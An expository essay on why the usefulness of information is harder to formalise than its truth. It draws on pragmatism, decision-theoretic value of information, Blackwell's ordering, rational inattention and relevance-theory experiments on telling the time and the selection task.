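# Why usefulness to people is harder to formalise than truth

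## What separates a useful statement from a true one

A statement is true if it matches how things are, and useful if it helps somebody do or decide something. Many fields have exact methods for settling whether a statement is true. Philosophers, economists, linguists, psychologists and computer scientists have all tried to formalise usefulness, but this has proved much harder.

The same statement can be equally accurate but more useful for one purpose than another. Suppose a stranger asks a passer-by for the time. Her watch reads 3:08 and she answers "ten past three". If he is meeting a friend at half past, the answer is precise enough. If he is setting his watch, it will leave the watch two minutes fast. People seem to adjust their answers to the asker's purpose. In street experiments reported in *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time* (Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber, 2002),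 an estimated 94% of people rounded the time in response to a plain request, compared with 49% when the asker mentioned that his watch was wrong.

Several terms overlap in ordinary speech, so they need fixed meanings here. A statement is *true* if it matches how things are, regardless of who is asking or why. It is *useful* to a person if it improves what they can do or decide, judged by their own goals. It is *relevant* if it bears on a question, goal or decision at hand. A weather forecast is relevant to someone planning a picnic even if she heard it an hour ago, but hearing it again is of no use to her. Something is *salient* if it stands out and draws attention, whether or not it is relevant, like a flashing advertisement beside the departure board when you have a train to catch. To *formalise* something is to state it so exactly that a procedure could compute it from specified inputs.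 "The next train to Lille" is easy to formalise because a simple program can find it from the station, the time and the timetable.

A procedure can check whether "it is ten past three" is true using the sentence and an accurate clock. To check whether the sentence is useful, it also needs information about who is asking, what they want, what they already believe and what they could still do differently. Decision theory has an exact measure for this, the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the person learns something before making it. But someone has to supply those extra inputs before it can be calculated.

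### Four combinations

A statement can be true or false, and either kind can be useful or useless. "The bridge on your road is closed", said to a driver about to set off, is true and useful. In the lecture *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth*, the philosopher William James (1907) imagines being asked the time and replying that he lives at 95 Irving Street. The reply may be true, but it is useless to the person who asked. James adds that a false address would answer the question no worse, and that reply would be both false and useless. "Ten past three", said at 3:08 to a man on a stroll, is false but useful.

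This last combination covers two different things. The man on the stroll concludes, correctly, that he has plenty of time before half past three. Van der Henst and colleagues argue that inaccurate words are acceptable in conversation so long as the conclusions the listener is entitled to draw from them are true. A falsehood of this kind is useful because it is very close to a truth.

Other false beliefs might help people because they are false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* reports such an argument from the philosopher Allan Hazlett, who points out that people who judge accurately what others think of them tend to be more depressed than people who overestimate it. This is a correlation, and depression could perhaps cause the accuracy. But if the flattering belief does protect people, no nearby truth explains the benefit. A truth can also do harm, as in the same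 article's example of someone telling you how a film ends before you have seen it.

The four combinations are rather coarse, because usefulness comes in degrees and changes with time. It can also be negative. A wrong platform number is worse than no answer, since it sends the traveller to the wrong train. James describes a man lost and starving in the woods who finds what looks like a cow-path. If he supposes that there is a house at the end of it and follows the path, he saves himself. On another day he doesn't need the house, and the same true thought is useless to him. James concludes that a stock of "extra truths" is worth keeping in memory and in reference books, since almost anything may become important at some point. That is a good reason to store truths, but the man in the woods still has to recall the right one.

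### Trivial truths

Suppose someone sets out to collect as many truths as she can. A bucket holding a million grains of sand contains about 500 billion pairs of grains, and she could measure and record the distance between the grains in each pair. Every entry would be correct, but nobody would want any of them. If truth were the only standard, she would have no reason to stop measuring or to study astronomy instead.

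Philosophers use trivial truths to argue that inquiry aims at something besides truth. Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, presents the usual argument using two doors. Behind one is the distance between two grains of sand, and behind the other is the fact that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity. Both propositions are true, but an inquirer would plainly open the second door. Treanor also quotes William Alston's remark that, if multiplying truths were our only goal, we could do no better than memorise telephone directories.

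Grimm (2009), in *Epistemic Normativity*, compares three philosophers who all treat true belief as worth having for its own sake. Michael Lynch applies this to every truth, even the number of motes of dust on a desk, but adds that our other concerns usually outweigh so small a value. William Alston and Alvin Goldman find it hard to believe that every truth has this value, and limit it to topics of interest or importance. Goldman considers this a slight revision, but Grimm disagrees and offers a good counterexample. Someone carelessly counts the motes of dust on a desk and concludes that there are eighteen. Nobody is interested in the topic, yet we still judge the belief badly supported. Our standards for evidence therefore seem to apply whether or not anyone cares about the answer. The limit to "topics of interest" is also a large addition for anyone who hopes to formalise usefulness, because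 it leaves open whose interest counts, and when.

Treanor's own objection is that the argument counts sentences, which does not measure how much truth they contain. Someone who knows that Affan has a daughter and a son knows more than someone who knows only that he has a daughter, though each can state what they know in a single sentence. The sentence about stars may likewise contain more truth than the sentence about sand. If so, the inquirer at the doors does want truth, and as much of it as possible.

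This does seem to damage the argument as a claim about the ultimate aim of inquiry, but it matters much less in the case of the stranger in the street. He wants one small truth, and two words would serve him better than a lecture on the formation of stars, even though the lecture contains much more truth. Even with a perfect measure of how much truth a sentence contains, a speaker would still need some other way to choose what to tell him. Sass argues that true belief is the only basic value in this area and that the value of significant truths derives entirely from the value of truth. To argue this, he has to explain what makes a truth significant, so he too needs a way to pick out some truths from the rest.

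### James and Russell

James came close to denying that truth and usefulness are two separate properties, which would avoid the problem. In an earlier lecture, excerpted in *On Pragmatism and the Will to Believe*, he called truth "one species of good" and gave the name "true" to whatever proves good in the way of belief. He argued that if true ideas had done nothing for human life, nobody would have come to regard truth as precious or its pursuit as a duty. In *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth* he described the true as "only the expedient in the way of our thinking". The idea that saves the man in the woods is both true and useful, and James held that saying it is useful because it is true means the same as saying it is true because it is useful.

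James wrote that our ideas have to fit the facts we perceive, the relations of logic and arithmetic, and the truths we already hold, which leaves us very little freedom to believe whatever we like. He specified that "expedient" meant expedient in the long run and on the whole.

Bertrand Russell (1908), in an essay reprinted in *Philosophical Essays*, summed up James's position as the claim that a truth is anything which it pays to believe. To apply this test, you would have to compare the consequences of holding a belief with the consequences of rejecting it, and Russell thought this was often harder than answering the original question. It is easier, he wrote, to settle whether popes have always been infallible than to settle whether the effects of thinking them so are good on the whole. Many of the men of the French Revolution believed Rousseau's doctrines, and this changed Europe, but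 almost nobody could disentangle the effects of that belief, and people who managed it would still judge them according to their politics.

Russell also distinguished a sign of something from its meaning. If a library's catalogue lists a book, the library presumably has it, and checking the catalogue is quicker than searching the shelves. But when we say that the library has the book, we mean that the book itself is there, and a catalogue may list lost books. Russell granted that usefulness might similarly be a sign of truth, since he could think of few cases, if any, where it is clearly useful to believe something false. Hazlett's example suggests that he conceded too much. Russell still objected that usefulness is a poor sign of truth, because it is so often harder to establish than truth itself.

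Pragmatists protested that Russell had misrepresented James, but Russell (1959) replied in *My Philosophical Development* that he had never been able to see what else James's words could mean. The protest has some force, since James did insist on agreement with fact and on the long run. But those qualifications strengthen Russell's practical objection, because it is even harder to discover whether a belief is useful in the long run and on the whole than whether it is useful this week. James's own example also counts against merging truth and usefulness. He calls the address true although it doesn't help the person who wanted the time. He could answer that it helps other people, such as the postman, but "true" would still mean something different from "useful to this person now".

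Most writers since have kept truth and usefulness apart. One reason is that the distinction lets us explain why a belief helped. The man in the woods survived because there really was a house at the end of the path. Another reason is that people with opposed goals can accept the same truth. Elsewhere in *Philosophical Essays*, Russell observes that if truth does not depend on the people in a dispute, they can appeal to a standard outside themselves. Two rivals racing for the same train can agree that it is 3:08, even if only one of them welcomes the news.

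### Where the difficulty lies

Even after we distinguish usefulness from truth, we still have to explain usefulness. This is difficult because the explanation must account for people's goals, the mental process that selects information, and the situation.

People usually don't state the goal behind a request. A stranger might ask for the time without saying why he wants to know. Asking him would help, but only partly, because people have many goals at once, seldom rank them, and sometimes discover what they want only when they see the options.

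Scientists only partly understand how a limited mind finds what matters without examining everything it knows, which is called the relevance problem. The passer-by answers within a second or so, without first considering and rejecting the colour of her watch strap, the distance to the station and everything else she knows. An experienced doctor can often pick out the one fact that a patient needs to hear without being able to state a rule for picking it, so a programmer who wanted to copy the skill would have little to work from.

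A change in the situation can also change which facts are useful. If the stranger's friend rings to say that she is leaving at 3:11, the two minutes that did not matter before now do, even though his goal is still to meet her. A list of facts useful to him that was correct when somebody drew it up would already be out of date.

Truth often has an outside check. Two people who disagree about the time can consult a third clock, a surveyor can measure a field again, and a mathematician can go through a proof line by line. But many truths are hard to check. James thought that we cannot directly verify the overwhelming majority of our true ideas, including everything about the past, and he compared truth to a credit system in which beliefs pass like banknotes until somebody refuses them. Historians and economists argue for decades about causes. The statement "this answer was useful to Anna" is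 also a claim about the world, so it too is either true or false.

Unlike truth, usefulness depends on a person's goals. When historians argue about the causes of a war, the right answer doesn't depend on what any of them wants. To check whether an answer was useful to someone, we have to establish what that person was trying to do, then compare how they fared with how they would have fared without the answer, and nobody can observe the second outcome.

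Developers of conversational software face this problem in practice. A *language model* is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Prediction alone does not make its answers helpful, so developers show people several answers to the same request and ask which they prefer. They then train a second program, the *reward model*, to predict those preferences and score any answer, and they adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. The score is a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for usefulness. The people who supply the preferences are often not the people who will need the answers, and they usually choose before anyone has acted on an answer.

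## Usefulness as the improvement of a decision

People who rate a language model's answers have to guess how much each answer would help. In simple cases, decision theorists can calculate how much a piece of information would help before anyone acts, by comparing the choice a person would make without it to the choices she would make after receiving it. The calculation requires a *decision problem*, which is a set of possible actions, a set of possible states of the world, and a value for each action in each state. It also requires the person's *prior beliefs*, the probabilities she gives to the states before receiving the information.

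Suppose Anna is going for a walk and thinks the chance of rain is 0.4. Taking an umbrella is worth 7 points to her in any weather, because it keeps her dry but is a nuisance to carry. Going without one is worth 10 points if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, for an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Her best choice now is to take the umbrella.

Now suppose she can first consult a forecaster who is never wrong. If he predicts rain, she takes the umbrella and gets 7. If he predicts dry weather, she leaves it at home and gets 10. She doesn't yet know which she will hear, but on average she can expect 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 10 = 8.8. The forecast is therefore worth 8.8 − 7 = 1.8 points to her. This difference is the *value of information*. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives a general formula, which comes to this when there are finitely many states and messages:

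V = Σₘ P(m) · maxₐ Σₛ P(s | m) · u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s)

Here s is a state, a is an action, m is a message she might receive, and u(a, s) is the value of action a in state s. The first half is her average result if she waits for the message and then chooses the best action. The second half is the best she can do now.

A true report can be worth nothing by this measure. If Anna learns something that lowers the chance of rain from 0.4 to 0.35, her expected score without an umbrella rises to 6.5 points, which is still less than the 7 she gets with one, so she takes it. She would leave it at home only if the chance fell below 0.3. Her friend Tom doesn't mind getting wet and gives a soaking 8 points. He does better without an umbrella in any weather, so even the perfect forecast is worth 0 to him.

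The same applies to forecasters who are right only some of the time. One who is right 80% of the time, in wet and dry weather alike, is worth 0.88 points to Anna. One who is right 60% of the time knows something about the weather but is worth nothing to her, because the chance of rain after he predicts dry weather is still about 0.31, which is too high to change what she does.

A second adviser can be more useful if he is biased towards the first adviser's opinion than if he is independent. Liang sets an exercise in which you must guess which of two equally likely states is true, with the help of an adviser who is right three times in four. A second, independent adviser of the same quality adds nothing. If he agrees with the first, you keep your original guess, and if he disagrees, you are back to even odds. In a further exercise, based on work by Meyer, the second adviser leans towards the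 first one's opinion, and consulting him helps. In the most extreme version, he always agrees when the first adviser is right and agrees half the time when the first is wrong. When he disagrees, you know that the first adviser was wrong and can switch your guess, which raises your overall chance of guessing correctly from 75% to 87.5%.

### Free information

Anna can ignore any forecast she likes, so it seems that a free one can't hurt her. The statistician I. J. Good proved a theorem to this effect in 1967. Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Good was answering a puzzle set by the philosopher A. J. Ayer about a bet on a horse called Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey is riding, and another given everything we know about the race. On the theory of probability Ayer was attacking, both numbers are correct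 relative to their evidence, so he asked why we should base our bet on the second. Good answered that choices based on more evidence have a higher expected payoff. Torsell shows that the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson had published a similar argument in 1931, and Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage also proved versions before Good did.

The proof is short. Someone who acts without looking has to pick one action for every possible message, while someone who looks can pick the best action for each. On average she can't do worse, since she can still pick the same action every time, and she does better unless a single action is best after every message. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximise total income and can set taxes state by state. If it gives each state the tax regime that maximises that state's income, the total will be at least as high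 as under any single national regime.

The theorem concerns only expected payoffs, so a particular forecast can still mislead Anna. It also covers only free information, which means that getting it takes no money or time and involves giving up no other opportunity. Very little of what people read is free in this sense. Finally, the theorem requires that looking at the information doesn't affect the events the payoffs depend on.

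Ahmed and Salow argue that even free information can do harm. They imagine an unmarked clock with one hand that can point in any of 60 directions. You can judge its position only to within one step, so if the hand is at 53, you can tell from a glance only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so you think the position is probably even when it is odd. At an even position you make the opposite mistake. If someone offers you a bet on "odd" and a bet on "even", each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if it wins, you will buy the losing bet after a glance. You know this in advance, so you would do better not to look.

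You might object that you could work backwards, since the hand must be at 53 if you learned exactly "52, 53 or 54". Ahmed and Salow reply that a glance doesn't tell you exactly what you learned. They accept that this is debatable, and the case gives Anna little reason to worry, because she can tell whether the forecaster predicted rain. But it does show that Good's proof requires a list of distinct messages, fixed in advance, and a person who knows which one she received. The theorem also assumes precise probabilities. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that it does not carry over to people with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who puts the chance of rain somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5, at least under the existing decision theories they consider plausible.

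### Comparing two sources

Good compared having a source with having none. People more often have to choose between two sources. It would be convenient to know which is more useful without asking what they want it for.

In one case, we can say that one forecast is at least as useful as another without knowing the goal. Suppose Anna has the original forecast, while her neighbour hears it over a bad telephone line and gets it the wrong way round one time in ten. Anna could produce a forecast just like his by rolling a ten-sided die and reversing the message whenever she rolls a one. She can therefore use her forecast to achieve anything he can achieve with his, whatever the goal. Statisticians call his version a *garbling* of the original.

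One source of information is at least as good as another for every decision-maker exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. The statistician David Blackwell showed in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) that the original is at least as good as the garbled copy for every purpose, but he could prove the converse only where there are two possible states. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credited Sherman and Stein with extending the result to all experiments with finitely many outcomes, and then proved it without that limit on outcomes.

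The converse is harder to prove. Liang considers every pattern of behaviour each source makes possible, where a pattern specifies how often you take each action in each state. If the second source is not a garbling of the first, it makes possible some pattern that the first does not. The patterns possible with the first source form a solid shape without dents, so a flat plane can separate the new pattern from all of them. The slope of this plane gives a set of payoffs under which the second source is strictly better.

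In most pairs of information sources, neither is a garbled copy of the other, and which is more useful depends on the purpose. A cyclist who only minds rain will prefer a rain forecast to a frost warning, while a gardener who only minds frost will prefer the warning. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) cites research that ranks all sources of information, but only for investment decisions.

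Measuring how much information each source provides does not help either. Information theorists measure uncertainty in *bits*, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, give a numerical example that is easier to follow as a medical story. A patient has either a harmless condition that clears up by itself (probability 3/8), one that only drug B cures (3/8), or one that only drug C cures (1/4). The doctor can run one of two tests and then give one drug. Each test is positive half the time.

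| Result | Harmless | Needs B | Needs C | Chance that the best drug cures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test negative | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| First test positive | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second test negative | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Second test positive | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Using the first test to choose a drug, the doctor cures half of her patients, and using the second she cures 3/8. But the second test removes more uncertainty about the patient's condition, about 0.66 bits compared with about 0.31. The second test doesn't help her, because she could also cure 3/8 of her patients by giving everyone drug B without testing. It mainly identifies patients with the harmless condition, and what she does makes no difference to them.

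### Scoring beliefs by accuracy

Some philosophers keep the mathematics of decision theory but apply it to beliefs instead of actions, and replace practical payoffs with a score that usually measures accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) surveys this approach, known as *epistemic utility* theory. One popular measure, the Brier score, gives each belief a penalty equal to the square of the gap between your confidence and the truth, which counts as 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. If Anna is 0.4 confident of rain and it stays dry, her penalty is 0.16. The report that lowered her confidence to 0.35 would have cut the penalty to about 0.12, although it was worth nothing for her decision about the umbrella.

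Good's theorem has a counterpart for accuracy. If the score is *strictly proper*, which means that anyone with coherent probabilities expects to do best by keeping them, then any free investigation that might change a person's beliefs has a positive expected gain in accuracy. Someone who cared only about accuracy would therefore always have a reason to find out more, whatever the subject. In the practical version, the investigation must also be able to change a choice.

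In the simplest versions, every proposition also counts equally, so trivial truths score as well as important ones. The obvious fix is to multiply each score by a weight for how interesting or important the proposition is. Fixed weights cause no mathematical trouble, but somebody has to choose them, and the accuracy score provides no basis for the choice.

Ben Levinstein objects that fixed weights are not enough, because the importance of a proposition can depend on what happens. Facts about a stranger's well-being will matter a great deal to you if you meet and fall in love, and much less if you never meet. But if the weights vary this way, the score is no longer strictly proper. Suppose that accuracy about rain matters three times as much to Anna if it does rain. Her evidence makes her 40% confident of rain, but she would now expect the best score from being 67% confident, which her evidence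 doesn't support. This seems to me a serious problem for turning a measure of truth into a measure of usefulness by adding weights.

### Small worlds

The formula covers only the goals, actions and states that somebody has listed. Savage called a situation described in this limited way a "small world". Anna's walk is a small world with two actions and two states.

Useful information is often about something the model left out. Suppose a neighbour tells Anna that a bus now stops outside her door and goes where she was planning to walk. This might help her more than any forecast, but the formula can't give it a value, because taking the bus was not among her actions and "there is a bus" was not among the messages she might receive. Somebody could add the bus to the model afterwards, but by then she would already know about it.

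Longer lists don't solve this, and their length doubles with each true-or-false fact added. Ten such facts give 1,024 possible states, and thirty give more than a billion. Some critics conclude that real situations are too open-ended for any such list.

The payoffs also need a source. Savage proved that if a person's preferences over a rich enough set of acts obey a few coherence rules, exactly one set of probabilities fits them, along with a scale of values that is fixed except for its zero and unit. In principle, a theorist could work out Anna's 7, 10 and 0 from her choices. But Savage counted every way of assigning outcomes to states as an act, so Anna would need settled preferences about an enormous number of acts, most of which she has never considered. And because the zero and unit are arbitrary, the theory gives no way to compare 1.8 points of Anna's with 1.8 points of Tom's. Experimenters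 can avoid these difficulties by inventing a game and setting the payoffs themselves.

### The cost of thinking

The formula also ignores the attention that using information takes. Anna has to find the forecast, read it and work out what to do, and a decision worth 1.8 points may not justify the effort. The natural correction is to subtract that effort, measured in points, from the expected payoff, so that she looks for the information with the highest expected payoff after the subtraction.

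Economists who study *rational inattention*, an approach that goes back to Christopher Sims, usually charge a fixed price per bit. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) gives the standard form, in which a person maximises her average payoff minus the price multiplied by the *mutual information* between the state and her action. This is the number of bits that her action reveals, on average, about the state. If Anna always takes the umbrella, her action reveals nothing about the weather and she pays nothing. Matějka and McKay worked out how often such a person takes each action in each state:

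P(a | s) = P(a) · 2^(u(a, s)/c) / Σ_b P(b) · 2^(u(b, s)/c)

Here c is the utility she loses for each bit of information, P(a) is how often she takes action a overall, and the sum runs over all her actions b. When c is small, she nearly always takes the best action for the state, but when c is large, she mostly takes her usual actions whatever the state.

Suppose each bit of information takes 1 point from Anna's score. Complete certainty about the weather would take 0.97 bits and leave her with 8.8 − 0.97 = 7.83 points. Her best plan uses less information, about 0.69 bits, and leaves her with slightly more, 7.91 points. Under this plan she goes without the umbrella on 91% of dry days and 1% of wet ones, so nearly all of her mistakes fall on dry days, when carrying the umbrella loses her only 3 points. If each bit took more than about 7.6 points, she should stop looking and always take the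 umbrella.

Including the cost of attention is an improvement because it explains why a sensible person might ignore relevant information. But the answer depends entirely on that cost, and economists have to make assumptions about the mind to set it. According to *Entropy-Regularized Inference* (2025), most applications assume a cost based on mutual information. The paper instead derives the cost from a way of scoring predictions, but that derivation is not evidence that human attention works this way.

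There are reasons to doubt that it does. Liang notes that this measure of uncertainty does not change if we relabel the states. It therefore implies that, if the probabilities are the same, telling 3:08 from 3:09 on a distant clock is as hard for Anna as telling three o'clock from nine. This seems implausible, because the clock's hands barely move between 3:08 and 3:09.

*Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025) raises a different problem. Suppose a traveller's ticket is marked A or B, and she should board only if the train has the same letter. If all combinations are equally likely, her decision whether to board reveals one bit, which is whether the letters match. The standard cost function counts only that bit, although she may have had to read both letters, which takes two. The paper adds a second term for the uncounted reading, with a parameter for its weight,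 so the modeller now has two numbers to choose.

The theory also leaves out the effort of finding the best plan. Anna's optimal rule for paying attention is much harder to work out than her original decision. *Ancestral origins of environmental (in)attention* (2025) gives the usual defence that the model applies where people have had time to adapt, so that they think the plan through once and reuse it many times with little effort. This is plausible for somebody who walks to work every morning, but less so for somebody facing a new question, who has no plan to reuse.

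*Resource-rational* models, which psychologists such as Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have developed, describe the process of thinking in more detail. The modeller proposes some mental operations, specifies how much time or effort each takes, and works out which way of using them gives the best result after subtracting the value of that time and effort. For example, Anna might judge the chance of rain by recalling mornings that looked like this one. Each memory improves her estimate a little and takes a second or two, so at some point she should stop and go out. To calculate when, the modeller has to assume that people judge rain by recalling mornings, and know how long each memory takes and how much Anna values her time. Psychologists can measure some of this, such as how quickly people respond, but they can't observe most of the operations directly.

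Researchers can instead estimate the cost of information from people's choices. In *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026), this cost varies with the situation, since clearly organised information takes less effort to use. This is reasonable, but it risks circularity. If Anna ignores a forecast, a researcher can always suppose that she found it hard to concentrate that morning. The estimate is informative only if it also predicts what she does when the payoffs change.

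Engineers can set a limit on attention instead of guessing how the mind works. *Epistemic Throughput* (Lei You, 2026) studies a reader who can skim K documents quickly but check only B of them properly, which is common now that AI systems can produce plausible text at almost no cost. Only a fraction p of the documents are informative, and skimming a document gives a weak hint, worth J bits, about whether it is one of them. The share of checked documents that are informative is then roughly p + k√(JK/B), where k is at most about 0.59. Suppose 1% of documents are informative, each hint is worth a thousandth of a bit, and the reader skims 10,000 documents to choose 100 to check. She would find about one informative document by checking at random, and up to about 20 by skimming first. Because of the square root, she has to skim four times as many documents to double the benefit of skimming. She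 will often gain less than the formula allows. If the scores from skimming follow a bell curve, so that very few documents stand out, the benefit grows only logarithmically.

This result helps in dividing up a reader's time, but You measures success by how much uncertainty the reader removes about a question somebody has already chosen. By that measure, the doctor should prefer the second test to the first, even though it wouldn't help her cure any more patients.

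## Relevance theory: effect against effort

A listener also has to balance benefit against effort, but she usually has no list of actions and payoffs to work from. Paul Grice argued in lectures in 1967 that she can rely on the speaker to cooperate, and he set out maxims that a cooperative speaker follows. The maxim of *quality* tells speakers to try to say what is true, and not to say what they believe is false or lack evidence for. The maxim of *relation* is "Be relevant". Suppose you ask how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and hear that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The remark about prison seems irrelevant unless the speaker thinks your friend might be dishonest, so you take that to be what the speaker means. But Grice left "relevant" undefined, and *Conversational Implicatures* (Unger and Buschmeier, 2025) notes that he did not explain how the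 listener gets from the remark to the idea of dishonesty.

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson tried to fill both gaps with *relevance theory*, from their book *Relevance* (1986). They use "relevant" more narrowly than most people do. In their sense, information is more relevant to someone the greater its effects on her beliefs and the less effort she needs to process it.

In relevance theory, a remark can have three main kinds of effect. Suppose Peter hears that the next train to Manchester leaves at 5:30. If he knows that the walk to the station takes twenty minutes, he can conclude that he should set off by 5:10, which he could not have worked out from the remark or his prior knowledge alone. If he already half remembered that the train left at 5:30, the remark strengthens that belief. If he thought it left at six, he gives that belief up. An effect contributes to relevance only if it improves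 his picture of the world, so a false conclusion does not make the remark more relevant.

Unlike the value of information, this measure does not require a decision to change. The weather report made no difference to Anna's choice about the umbrella, but it still had some relevance in Sperber and Wilson's sense because it changed a belief.

*Relevance theory explains the selection task* (Sperber, Cara and Girotto, 1995) compares three answers that Mary could give when Peter asks about the train. She could tell him that it leaves at 5:30, some time after four, or 7,500 seconds after 3:25. The first answer is more relevant than "some time after four" because Peter can draw more conclusions from it, and more relevant than the answer in seconds because it gives him the same departure time without any arithmetic.

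### How a listener finds the meaning

Sperber and Wilson's *cognitive principle* is that human minds tend to maximise relevance. Unger and Buschmeier illustrate it with two black dots on the wall above your desk. You ignore both until one seems to move. It might be a spider, which you would want to remove, so you get up and look at that dot first.

According to their *communicative principle*, anyone who speaks to you is asking for your attention, and so implies that her remark is relevant enough to be worth processing and as relevant as she is able and willing to make it. She may be mistaken or dishonest about this, but you can still use the assumption to work out what she means. You consider interpretations in the order they come to mind, and stop at the first that is as relevant as you expected. This is sensible because a speaker who wants you to understand her will try to make the intended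 interpretation the easiest to find.

Suppose Peter asks Mary whether she wants to go to the Smiths' party, and she replies, "They came to our party." Peter expects an answer, but the remark doesn't give one directly, so he needs another belief to connect it to his question. The first to come to mind may be that it is customary to return visits. Together with the remark, this implies that Mary wants to go, which answers his question, so he looks no further. As Sperber and colleagues point out, he could also infer that Mary isn't too upset at the risk of meeting the Joneses there, but he has no reason to think she meant to tell him so. If the Smiths had broken a window at the earlier party, he might have thought of that first and taken the same words as a no.

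### Telling the time

In *Truthfulness and Relevance*, Wilson and Sperber (2002) argue that listeners expect speakers to be relevant, rather than truthful as Grice's maxim of quality suggests. They point out that people constantly speak loosely or figuratively and nobody objects. For example, nobody is misled when someone who needs a few minutes says "I'll be ready in a second."

The experiments in which Van der Henst and colleagues asked strangers the time were a test of this view. Rounding to "ten past three" might make things easier for the listener, but it might also just save the speaker trouble. On a watch with hands it is easier to round than to read the exact minute, while on a digital watch it is easier to read out the digits. The experimenters therefore asked male science students in Paris, many of whom wore digital watches. They did not compare each answer with the watch, but estimated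 how many people rounded from the answers themselves. One minute in five is a multiple of five, so 20% of answers would be multiples of five even if nobody rounded. This gives the formula:

share who round = (share of answers that are multiples of five − 20%) / 80%

An estimated 97% of the 49 students whose watches had hands rounded the time, compared with 57% of the 38 with digital watches. More than half of the digital group seem to have taken extra trouble to give a less accurate answer. Van der Henst and colleagues conclude that they did it for the listener's sake. Habit is another possible explanation, since people used to saying times like "ten past three" may round automatically, even when their watch shows the exact minute.

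Habit is less likely to explain the fall from 94% to 49% when the asker said his watch was wrong. Everyone in that experiment had a watch with hands, and laziness or doubts about the accuracy of their own watches should have affected both groups equally.

In a third experiment, the asker mentioned an appointment at a particular time but did not say how exact the answer should be. When the appointment was 16 to 30 minutes away, 97% of people rounded the time. When it was at most 14 minutes away, 75% did. The difference between 3:28 and 3:30 may matter a lot to someone about to have an appointment at 3:30, and some of the strangers apparently worked this out in the few seconds they took to answer.

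These results are good evidence that speakers adjust their accuracy to the listener's needs, but weaker evidence for relevance theory in particular, because nobody measured how much effort the listeners saved. A speaker who wanted only to improve the listener's decisions would also be more exact shortly before an appointment, and later experiments were needed to separate the two explanations.

### The selection task

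Sperber and colleagues manipulated effect and effort separately, using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, G, 7 and 8. You have to choose only the cards you need to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 7 on the other". The right choice is A and 8, because only an A without a 7 would break the rule. Nothing on the back of the 7 could break it. Only about 10% of people get this right, and most choose A and 7, or A alone.

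Sperber and colleagues argue that most people draw a few conclusions from the rule as they interpret it, and stop when it seems relevant enough. They then choose the cards that would check those conclusions, without reasoning about how to test the rule itself. One easy conclusion is that some card has both an A and a 7, so people turn over those two. They would choose correctly if they took the rule as denying that any card has an A without a 7. People sometimes use "if" sentences as denials. If Peter suggests buying some cheap champagne and Mary replies, "If it is real champagne, then it is expensive", she means that there isn't any cheap champagne.

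This suggested that the puzzle would be easy if the experimenter made exceptions to the rule easy to picture, which reduces effort, and told a story in which it matters whether there are any, which increases effect. In one story, a clerk doubts that bachelors will volunteer to look after visiting children, and bets that "if a volunteer is male, then he is married". Here 65% of students chose the right cards, compared with 16% when the clerk bet that male volunteers would be dark-haired. In another experiment, the prince of an invented country boasts that it has no serious economic problems. When his rule was that everyone of working age has a job, 70% chose correctly, compared with 25% when it was that everyone over 65 has no job, although the rest of the story was worded almost identically.

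The most informative experiment used a machine that prints a number on one side of each card and a letter on the other. All 84 students tested the same rule, that a card with a 6 on the front has an E on the back. To raise the effect, half of them read that the machine had been breaking this rule and that someone had just repaired it. To lower the effort, half read that the machine prints only 4 or 6 and only A or E, so that the exception is simply a 6 with an A. For the others, it was a 6 with any letter but E. The percentages who chose correctly, with 21 students in each group, were:

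| | Exception easy to picture | Exception hard to picture |
|---|---|---|
| Machine had been faulty | 57% | 38% |
| No fault mentioned | 38% | 5% |

Both changes helped, as Sperber and colleagues had predicted. But the groups were small, and the difference between 57% and 38% was not statistically significant on its own. The experiment shows fairly clearly that either change helps, but less clearly that making both helps more than making one.

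The theory also offers an explanation for an older result. About 60% of people succeed when the rule is that a card with an A does *not* have a 7. The right cards are then A and 7, the two that the rule mentions, so the psychologist Jonathan Evans suggested that people just pick the cards mentioned. Sperber and colleagues think people correctly understand the rule as a denial. They cite a study by Cara and Broadbent in which 90% of participants solved all four logic problems based on a negative rule, compared with 17% for an ordinary one. People who understand negative rules that well are probably not just matching words, although they could still do so when choosing cards.

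Most people choose correctly in the selection task when the rule is a law, such as a minimum age for drinking beer. Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby argue that this is because specialised mental mechanisms, including one for social contracts, take over from general comprehension. Sperber and Girotto (2002) reject this explanation in *Use or misuse of the selection task?*, arguing that comprehension usually determines the answer before any other kind of reasoning can contribute. The machine experiment seems to support Sperber and Girotto, since a machine that prints the wrong letter has not broken a social contract.

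### The missing unit

The main objection to relevance theory is that effect and effort have no agreed units. In the train example, "5:30" is clearly more relevant than either alternative, because it has more effect than one for no more effort, and takes less effort than the other for the same effect. But suppose Mary had to choose between "some time after four" and "7,500 seconds after 3:25". The second tells Peter more but takes longer to work out. To rank them, we would need to know how much extra effort an extra conclusion is worth, and the theory has no rule for this. Blackwell's ordering likewise leaves most pairs of sources unranked.

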